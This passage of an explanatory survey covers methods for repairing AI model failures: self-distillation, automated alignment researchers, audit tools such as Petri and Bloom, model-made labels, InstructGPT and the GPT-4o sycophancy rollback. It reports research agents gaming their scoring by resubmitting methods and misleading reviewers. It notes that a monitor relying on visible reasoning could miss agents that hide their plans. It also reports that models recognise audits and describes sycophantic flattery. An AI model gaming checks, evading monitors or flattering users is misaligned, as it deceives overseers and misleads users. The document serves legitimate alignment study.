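Changing a few selected layers succeeded consistently only on Qwen. On gemma, it taught the agent never to ask questions, even when all three items fitted the request. Ordinary fine-tuning passed nine of its ten runs on models other than Qwen. On Qwen, it made the agent ask too few useful questions and start repeating questions the user had already answered.

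The failures resemble the shortcut from AdaTest's first immigration repair. "Never ask" is a simpler rule than "ask only if the request is ambiguous", and it fits all the corrections. When training could change only three of gemma's 26 layers, gemma could not learn the corrections at all. With eight to twelve, it learned never to ask, even though the good replies in the training data contradict that rule. With eighteen, it learned to stop asking only when the request was clear.

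Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which kind of fine-tuning a model needs, each based on a measurement they could make before training. Both rules failed on new models, and the researchers did not fit a third to the same five cases. For now, a developer would have to try both kinds of fine-tuning and test each on the requests where the old behaviour was right.

### Training at the point of the mistake

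The corrections in that experiment were complete replies, which were short and had only one right version. For a long task, a supervisor can more easily point to a bad step and explain what was wrong with it. On-policy self-distillation can train a model on such an explanation without anyone writing out the better step.

Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each next token. In self-distillation, both are the same model, but the teacher also sees a hint. In the on-policy version, the student generates the text on which the two are compared, so it trains on situations its own choices lead to, including its mistakes. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with the off-policy version, in which the model sees the hint while generating the text.

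In the notation of *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026), $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, and $c$ is the extra information. The student and teacher give the next token $a$ the probabilities

$$p_t(a)=\pi_\theta(a\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad q_t(a)=\pi_\theta(a\mid c,x,y_{<t}).$$

If $S$ is the set of tokens in the step that needs correcting, one form of the loss is

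$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,q_t\big)\Big],$$

where the average is over the student's attempts. Training changes the student and treats $q_t$ as a fixed target.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, used this idea to train its coding model Composer 2.5. Cursor explains that a reward for a whole attempt makes it hard to tell which decision went wrong, especially when the fault is local, such as a bad tool call or a confusing explanation. Its developers write a short hint and insert it where the fault occurred. In an example from TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026), an agent makes a bad tool call and the hint is a reminder of the available tools.

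Suppose that, without the hint, the agent gives a 90% probability to a tool that does not exist and 10% to the right one, and that the hint changes these to 5% and 95%. The loss at that choice is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.05}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.95}\approx2.4.$$

If the hint made no difference, the loss would be zero. After training, the agent should tend to choose the right tool without the reminder. Written criticism doesn't by itself provide numbers to train on, so the method gets them from how the model responds to the criticism. According to *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), the method can therefore learn from failed attempts even if nobody knows the right action at every step.

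The hint need not come from a person. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses feedback such as a summary of the tests that a program failed. The model reads the feedback and, instead of writing a new program, recalculates how likely it would have been to write each part of the original. Training then lowers the probability of the parts it would now avoid.

### Finding the right step

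All of this depends on choosing the right step. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for customer-service agents, trains at the first decision the model got wrong. Suppose an agent opens the wrong customer's account and then makes six sensible decisions based on it. Correcting the sixth would be pointless, because an agent that had opened the right account would never have faced it. CARE also records what the model could see when it made the first bad decision, so that the student trains only on that information even though the teacher can use hindsight.

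An agent will still sometimes open the wrong account, and it then needs to notice and go back. *PivotOPD* (2026) therefore lowers the probability of the mistake and also trains for recovery, starting after the mistake and teaching replies that the student would rarely have produced without help. Training for recovery too seems worthwhile when the first bad decision can be undone, as it can here, but prevention matters much more when it can't, such as when the agent deletes the customer's account.

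Some systems let a model choose which step to correct. *SCOPE* (2026) first trains an agent to locate mistakes and write advice for correcting them, then has it review its own attempts. This could save people a lot of reading, but the agent will not correct mistakes it does not recognise.

The size of the disagreement between student and teacher is a poor guide to where the mistake is. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined the token where they disagreed most in code-writing tasks. That token was unrelated to the program's logic, such as part of a comment, in 45% to 71% of cases, and it was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9%. A hint can change how a model describes its code more than it changes the code. CoAlign's search also relied on disagreement, but it showed each case to a user who could reject it. A person who points to the faulty line provides the same check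 here.

The teacher also has to do better with the hint than without it. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* starts from the idea that a sufficiently capable model can understand a worked solution and teach the version of itself that has not seen it. A hint about someone's email preferences would plausibly help, since most chatbots can write a short email when asked. A hint is less certain to help with a math problem that the model does not know how to solve.

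In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation on competition mathematics, using only problems the student currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the student's probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's. If accuracy had been equally likely to rise or fall in each configuration, all eight would have changed in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The same training raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when they did not concentrate on failures.

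This is a concern for any method that looks for failures to train on. Labelling failures may still be useful, since the student could not yet solve the problems used here, and AdaTest's repairs mixed failures with an equal amount of ordinary data. But the result is a good reason to keep successes in the training set, and to judge a repair by the model's later behaviour rather than by how well it copies the teacher.

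Repeated rounds might add risks. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* is about the possibility, stated in its title, that a series of apparently harmless rounds gradually misaligns a model. Each round starts from a model that the previous one changed, so a developer who compares each new model only with its immediate predecessor could miss a slow drift. Comparing it with the original model as well would help, as CoAlign does for the base data.

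### The corrections that ordinary users supply

Developers may not need to hire many people to point out mistakes, because users already do it while they work. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Claude's consumer website from two weeks in April and May 2026. In 49.7% of them, they found friction, which they defined as anything that slowed a user's progress towards their goal.

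Users actively tried to resolve the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. They made a direct repair, such as correcting the output or supplying missing information, in 49.7% of these conversations and reworded the request in another 22.3%. These figures imply that about a quarter of all the conversations in the sample, or more than 60,000, contained a repair.

Many of these are not labels of failures in the sense used here. Pasting in a document the model could not open counts as a repair, but it does not mean the model gave a wrong answer. Shao and colleagues attributed 19.4% of the friction to the user alone, usually because the request left something out, and 38.6% to the model alone. They attributed the remaining 42.0% to both, as when a user makes a vague request and the model misreads it. It is then unclear whether the model should have guessed better or asked.

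Some user responses would be harmful to learn from. The active responses that Shao and colleagues describe include pressuring the model to get past a refusal by claiming urgency or authority. If a developer treated every objection as a correction, persistent users could train the model to give in, so someone still has to decide which objections point to real failures.

Users' most useful responses were often specific. Challenging the model's reasoning led to clarification, a better result or learning in 81.5% of conversations, and correcting a factual error did so in 76.8%. Rewording a request led to these outcomes less often. A specific complaint is also more useful for writing a hint, because it identifies what was wrong. But the study does not show that specific complaints caused the better outcomes, since users may find it easier to be specific about problems that are easy to solve.

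These numbers depend on a model's reading of the conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only summaries and totals from Clio, Anthropic's analysis tool. They had tested each classification on ten public conversations and revised its instructions until the model got all ten right, which is weak evidence that it classifies new conversations correctly. Anthropic (2026) warns that some questions that worked on the public conversations produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The broad finding that users often correct the model is more reliable than the exact percentages.

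Users also fix many things without telling the model. Shao and colleagues point out that people may edit an output after the conversation ends, and the data doesn't record those edits. Deleting two paragraphs from an overlong email shows what the user wanted as clearly as a complaint would, but only a tool that can see the final email could learn from the deletion.

Cursor's editor is closer to that position, and the company trains its coding model on feedback inferred from how people use it. Cursor reports that it can collect this feedback, update the model, test for regressions and release the new version in about five hours. The feedback is noisy and needs large batches, so this process is better suited to finding what many users want than to learning one person's taste in emails.

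### Keeping a correction in the prompt or training it in

One person's taste may be better kept out of the shared model. If one user asked for short work emails and the developer trained the model to write them, everyone else would get short work emails too. The developer can instead store the correction in that user's prompt, or in a memory from which the software adds relevant notes to the prompt. The correction then affects only that user, who can read, edit and delete it.

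A stored correction takes effect immediately. But Stephan and colleagues note that the model has to process it again with every request, and that it becomes harder to tell which corrections apply as they accumulate. Fifty corrections of thirty tokens each would add 1,500 tokens to a request that might need only one correction. A memory that selects corrections for each request adds fewer tokens, but it can select the wrong ones.

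An instruction can also fail even when it is short and relevant. Zavattari and colleagues told the Qwen agent not to ask unnecessary questions, and the number of interventions rose in all three runs, from 67 to 80, 65 to 66, and 72 to 82. By contrast, total failures fell from about 90 to about 20 in 200 episodes with a method that changes the activations only when the two classifiers indicate that the request is clear and the agent is about to ask a question. This method leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial chatbots do not have. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B are small by current standards, and a stronger model may be better at following an instruction and recognising when it applies, so their results are only weak evidence against prompting in general.

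Training makes more sense if the correction is stable and many users share it, or if the model keeps failing to follow it in the prompt. It removes the need to repeat the instruction, but developers cannot delete a correction from the weights as they would delete a sentence from a prompt. LoRA adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, partly solve this problem because the developer can store them separately and remove them. Stephan and colleagues trained separate adapters for different pieces of feedback and then added them together in pairs. In ten pairs, the model followed both pieces about as well as it had followed each alone, with no increase in spread. This does not show what would happen with fifty adapters, or with two that conflict as CoAlign users' concepts did.

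A correction can also start as a sentence in the prompt and be trained into the model later. EvalGen's users often changed their criteria after seeing more outputs, and revising a sentence is much easier than retraining a model. Once the user stops revising the sentence, self-distillation can train the model to behave as though the sentence were still in its prompt. By then the user will probably have seen cases where the instruction went too far, and the developer can include these among the prompts on which the model's behavior should stay the same.

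Some corrections belong instead in the software that runs the agent. Before studying needless questions, Zavattari and colleagues noticed that three models asked a question, received the answer, and asked it again in 45% to 67% of episodes. The software was not showing the agent its earlier question. When the researchers included it, the problem disappeared in both models on which they tested the fix. Fine-tuning on the repeated questions might have hidden the fault, or taught the agent not to ask again when it had good reason to.

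## Anthropic's automated researchers: how much of the human's work a model can do

In the earlier experiments, people named the behaviour they wanted, found cases where the model departed from it, labelled those cases, and chose how to change the model. Models helped with parts of this work. For example, GPT-3 wrote most of AdaTest's candidate sentences. In more recent systems, models do whole tasks, including choosing how to fix the failures.

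### Choosing the repair

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that devise and test repairs on their own. A revised version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The work came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on ten kinds of failure, each in a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

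| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that a trick disguises | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
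| Deception | Under pressure, states what it otherwise treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Adds claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Games the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
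| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started with a survey of published methods, which four other agents had compiled, and a briefing. The briefing defined the failure, named three to five benchmarks (public tests with fixed scoring) and gave the model's current score on each, but contained no test questions.

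The agents could change almost anything about the training. They could use fine-tuning, DPO, shifts in the model's activations or a different way of picking the next token, and they could build their own data or take it from public sources. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from Claude or any other stronger model. Before each run, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and Claude monitors checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules. The agent then saw its score, posted the result to a shared forum and tried again.

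The score for a benchmark $b$ is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 8% on a third, the ordinary average is 36% but the geometric mean is 27%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the geometric mean is zero. Progress across all the benchmarks matters because agents that optimised for a single benchmark found methods that did not generalise, much as template sentences had failed to repair the duplicate-question model.

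According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### What the check on side effects let through

An evaluator tested each repaired model on general knowledge, maths problems and following instructions to catch interference. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for one of these scores fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose up to about 11 points and still pass.

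Many of the repairs came close to that limit. The score for following instructions fell in all ten reported repairs, and in five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten probably isn't. Anthropic's summary says the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", while the revised paper says more accurately that the check rules out a collapse. A model that mishandles one more request in ten has a new failure, which its user might not accept in exchange for the repair.

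### Claude against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method. The team then implemented each method and trained with it three times.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea, a much smaller difference than those averages suggest.

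Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see how their ideas scored and revise them. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and picking the best of that many noisy scores inflates the result, because some of the top method's lead will be luck.

Being unable to revise their ideas probably hurt the researchers' results a lot. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on side effects and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that result could have trained more gently and tried again. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method even shared a core idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. Both also mixed in true statements so that the model could not succeed by contradicting everything. The agent's method went further by using pairs of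 prompts that differed only in whether the statement they contained was true or false.

The agents' advantage therefore seems to come more from repeated testing than from better first ideas. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. The agents also relied heavily on work people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

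Agents can also run repeated tests cheaply. Five agents running for 48 hours cost \$960, at about \$4 an hour each and not counting the GPUs. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost \$1,200 at the rate the team paid.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents tried to mislead the reviewer or built training data that imitated a benchmark. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and relied partly on the agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning, so an agent that concealed its plans would be harder to catch.

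In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could change only the training data, and the team rejected any attempt that made one of the ten failures significantly worse. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Anthropic's own training had to prepare the model for much more, so the result does not show that 2,400 examples could replace that training.

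### Finding failures

The audits in that experiment used Petri, a tool Anthropic first released in 2025. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore, or picks one of the more than 170 that come with Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version. One model then talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. Another model scores the conversations, and Anthropic recommends that people review the most concerning ones.

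Petri explores broadly, while its companion tool *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour that the user chooses, which makes it closer to failure labelling. The user describes the behaviour and can add example conversations, and Bloom then works in four stages.

1. A model reads the description and writes a fuller account of what to look for and how it might arise.
2. It invents scenarios that could bring out the behaviour, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test.
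3. A model acts out each scenario, playing the user and any tools, and adapts to the replies until the behaviour appears or it runs out of turns.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

Gupta and colleagues built tests for four behaviours and ran them on 16 models. Conceiving, refining and generating the tests took only a few days. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

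To check the judge, the team labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean both ranked the conversations in the same order). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next at 0.75. Agreement was strongest at the two ends of the scale, which helps if the user mainly wants to know whether a behaviour clearly appeared. But the 40 conversations covered 12 behaviours, with three or four conversations for each, and the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so it is still worth labelling some conversations by hand when measuring a new behaviour.

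The team also gave models secret instructions to behave in ten odd ways and tested whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary models. It succeeded for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often as the instructed one.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the search may have been poor. For one of the odd behaviours, the altered model and the ordinary one differed by only about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about six points when other models ran them. Users also have to read sample scenarios and adjust the settings until the search tests what they intended, which Gupta and colleagues describe as the most hands-on part of the process.

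Another problem is that models can often tell they are being tested. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models a Petri audit beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell the difference would choose the audit 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and Opus 4.8 chose it 2% of the time. When the auditor revised each of its messages using criticism from the model under test, these figures rose to 26% and 7%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real code and system instructions, which raised the average from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking.

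The more realistic audits also found different failures. In ordinary audits, the auditor tended to make the harmful request openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. When the auditor placed the same harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, the model often complied. A developer who trained only on failures from the ordinary audits would have missed these cases.

### From one example to a repaired model

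*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) combines finding failures with fixing them. Its agent starts with a single example of bad behaviour and forms a hypothesis about the cause. It then makes small changes to the hypothesis and, for each version, uses Bloom to write 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones that look similar. It checks how often the model fails on each kind of request, then forms its next hypothesis. Like AdaTest's second batch of immigration labels, the harmless requests show the model where the correction should stop. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the replies, and a second agent chooses the mix of training data and the training settings.

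On an established sycophancy test, the repair lowered the failure rate of Qwen-2.5-7B from 68% to 42%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. On the agent's own held-out cases, the repaired model failed only 5.3% of the time, a result that would make the repair look nearly complete if it were the only one reported. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap also suggests the agent's examples covered only part of the problem.

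A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost its general abilities more easily, so the agent filled 85% of the training mix with ordinary data. The failure rate then fell by only a little over two points.

### Labelling

A3's judge supplied all the labels a person would once have given. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested what happens to a classifier when a model does the labelling. They collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used a language model to pick out the 25,974 about immigration. The task was to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

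Six paid annotators labelled 5,000 of the comments. The researchers used 3,800 of these, each labelled by one person, for training and kept the other 1,200, each labelled by several people, for development and testing. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled the whole collection. The researchers trained four small classifiers on each set of labels. The ranges in the table cover the four classifiers.

| | Human labels | GPT-5.2 labels | Qwen3.5 labels |
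|---|---|---|---|
| Comments used for training | 3,800 | 24,774 | about 24,700 |
| Hostile comments missed | 65–77 | 55–79 | 49–61 |
| Other comments wrongly flagged | 118–150 | 111–124 | 148–170 |
| F1 score on hostile comments | 0.57–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Errors made with over 90% confidence | 2–14% | 11–30% | 21–39% |

The model labels matched or beat the human labels at catching hostile comments. Qwen3.5's labels led to fewer misses with all four classifiers, though usually also to more false alarms. GPT-5.2's labels led to fewer misses with two of them. The human labels cost \$316 and GPT-5.2's cost \$28. Some of the gain came from having more labels, but GPT-5.2's labels still did slightly better than the human labels when both covered the same 3,800 comments.

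The classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. If a website sends only uncertain cases to its moderators, fewer of these errors will reach them. The extra confidence would also weaken any search for failures among a model's least certain outputs. Hakimi and colleagues attribute it to the model labels. But for the confidence figures, they compared classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels with classifiers trained on more than six times as many model labels, and a larger training set could also make a classifier more confident.

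The researchers tried four active-learning rules for choosing which comments to label, and none reliably beat random selection, whether people or models supplied the labels. They suggest that most of the benefit of selecting comments had already come from the first filter, which removed those that were not about immigration.

How the researchers asked for the labels mattered more. They asked separately whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays those groups negatively. When they asked GPT-5.2 a single overall question instead, it labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, compared with 34% under the two questions, apparently because it counted any negative comment that mentioned immigration. People's agreement on the single question was also low, at 0.175 in an early trial, not far above chance.

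Even with the two questions, both models flagged far more of the comments about border control than people did. The gap was 45 to 63 percentage points across all the setups the researchers tried. Few comments were on this topic, so the gap barely affected the overall scores.

### Naming the behaviour

In all of these systems, a person still decides what counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and read about 25 questions and 25 replies from each benchmark before accepting it. Someone has to give Bloom a description of the failure and A3 an example of it. Petri comes closest to automating the choice of failures because it can find bad behaviour that nobody asked about, but a person still has to decide whether that behaviour should count.

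The case for keeping a person is strongest for this job, because defining the behaviour is up to them. A newspaper might allow harsh attacks on immigration policy in its comments, while a support forum for refugees might not. A model could interpret such a comment correctly and still mislabel it. People also often work out what they want by grading outputs, as EvalGen's users did, so a person who hands over all the labelling may never notice that their description was incomplete.

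The labelling model may also have the same blind spots as the model in training. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that shared weights, data and training methods could make AI researchers' errors more correlated than human researchers' errors. In the automated-researcher study, Claude models devised the repairs, checked the code for cheating, and ran and judged the Petri audits. If Claude tends to overlook some form of deception, it could miss it at every stage. The public benchmarks were a more independent check, but only for the behaviours they cover. Using a model from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 made the same mistake about border control.

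One reply is that people can check the rules and a sample of the labels instead of labelling everything. In the TikTok study, for example, people wrote the two questions once, and GPT-5.2 applied them to nearly 26,000 comments. Sampling is also an efficient way to estimate the overall error rate. If people check 299 random labels and find no mistakes, the rate is unlikely to be above 1%.

However, a random sample can easily miss an error confined to one small topic. If one comment in 500 is about border control, 299 random comments will often include none. Looking for disagreements between two labelling models won't help if both make the same mistake. A person could instead check 15 comments from each of the 22 topics that Hakimi and colleagues identified, 330 in all. An excess of 45 points would then produce about seven disagreements among the 15 comments on border control. The person should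 label each comment before seeing the model's answer.

This works for TikTok comments because a person can judge each one in a few seconds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training against human review will tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that AI systems may propose solutions that rest on arguments people cannot evaluate. A reviewer would learn little from a sample of such solutions, even if it contained every error.

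## Failure labelling and large-scale preference training compared

Most of the models repaired by failure labelling so far already did their job fairly well. A model that has only been pretrained is much less useful, because it has only learned to continue text. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories. Preference training on a broad sample of prompts is one of the main ways developers turn such a model into one that answers requests.

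### What InstructGPT gained

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a test of spotting harmful text and of sensitivity to what different groups prefer. The first data set contained about 13,000 prompts, each with a good written reply, slightly more than the 10,000 given earlier. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.

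The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four replies contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. These gave less information than the same number of separate judgements would have, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data.

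The contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt also included examples of good answers. In tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only what is in the source, 21% of InstructGPT's replies included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

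These contractors had also produced the training data, so the model could have learned their tastes. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same vendors and may have had similar tastes.

Much of the gain seems to have come from the variety of the prompts, and a large number of labels on narrow tasks was a poor substitute for it. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks whose answers are easy to score, such as classification and answering questions. These tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

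InstructGPT also improved on requests that were rare in its training data. It wrote a story in French about a frog, although more than 96% of the data was in English, and it answered questions about computer code. The researchers show examples of these improvements but did not measure how often they occurred.

The training also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reversed most of the loss, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes, and it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to.

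Two of InstructGPT's remaining mistakes are the kind that failure labelling is meant to fix. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few questions with false premises, and that contractors had rewarded hedging because their instructions told them to value humility. They believed that having people deliberately search for such cases could greatly reduce both problems.

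### Whose preferences it learned

A model trained on pooled comparisons learns what a particular group of people favoured under particular instructions. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The contractors saw only the prompt, so they had to guess what the customer intended.

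The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To test how much their preferences differed, the researchers split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%, so preferences were fairly similar across groups within this pool. But to save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one person each, so it usually could not tell whether others would have disputed a given choice.

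Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, as with a filter for toxic comments, developers should train and test the model on labels that represent those users. They recommend removing disagreement between labellers that comes from slips and unclear instructions, but not disagreement that comes from different beliefs and experiences, because averaging that away discards information about what users want.

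Forcing raters to agree can make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll recount a study that used strict definitions to classify violence on television. Its labellers agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

A single user who labels their own target behaviour avoids this pooling, but the repaired model may suit only that user, and nobody else has checked whether their rule is sensible.

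### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Human judgements are now one of several sources of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first fine-tunes a model on good replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with a mix of reward signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. OpenAI does not publish the weight of each signal.

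People's choices also affect which models OpenAI releases. Before a launch, the company gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how they use the model.

Collecting comparisons is still expensive enough that companies are trying to use fewer of them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attempt at Google DeepMind, using prompts from a collection the company routinely uses to train its models. The method learns from choices between two replies, as InstructGPT did, but is designed to select more informative pairs.

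### Why a broad sample teaches little about a rare failure

Suppose a developer collects 30,000 comparisons, each between two replies to a different prompt. Among other things, the developer wants the chatbot to mention any dangerous interaction when a user asks about taking two medicines together. If 0.5% of the prompts are such questions, only 150 of the comparisons concern them.

Suppose that each reply independently has a 10% chance of leaving out the warning. Both replies then include it in 81% of the 150 comparisons, and both leave it out in 1%. A rater choosing between two such replies has to choose on other grounds, such as clarity or tone. Only the remaining 18%, or 27 comparisons, set a good reply against a failing one:

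$$30{,}000\times0.005\times(2\times0.9\times0.1)=27.$$

Even in these 27 comparisons, raters may sometimes prefer the reply without the warning, because it is shorter and may sound more reassuring. If they prefer it in one pair out of four, about seven of the comparisons will train the model to leave the warning out.

Ranking more replies at once would help, though each ranking would take much longer than a single comparison. With nine replies per prompt, the most InstructGPT's contractors saw, about 92 of the 150 rankings would include both a good reply and a failing one.

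A person searching for this failure could limit their questions to medicines. If 10% of the replies failed, they would find about 50 failures in 500 replies, which would take a little over eight hours to read at a minute each. Adding the missing warning to each failed reply would produce 50 comparisons in which the better reply is known, nearly twice as many as in the broad sample. Collecting the 30,000 comparisons at a minute each would take 500 hours.

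The model would also learn a lot about writing stories, explaining code and answering politely from those 500 hours, but almost nothing about any of these from the 50 corrections. The developer would also need to include some harmless combinations of medicines, or the model might warn people about those too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Broad feedback can also push a model towards a failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

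OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, criticised that account as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more detailed.

According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

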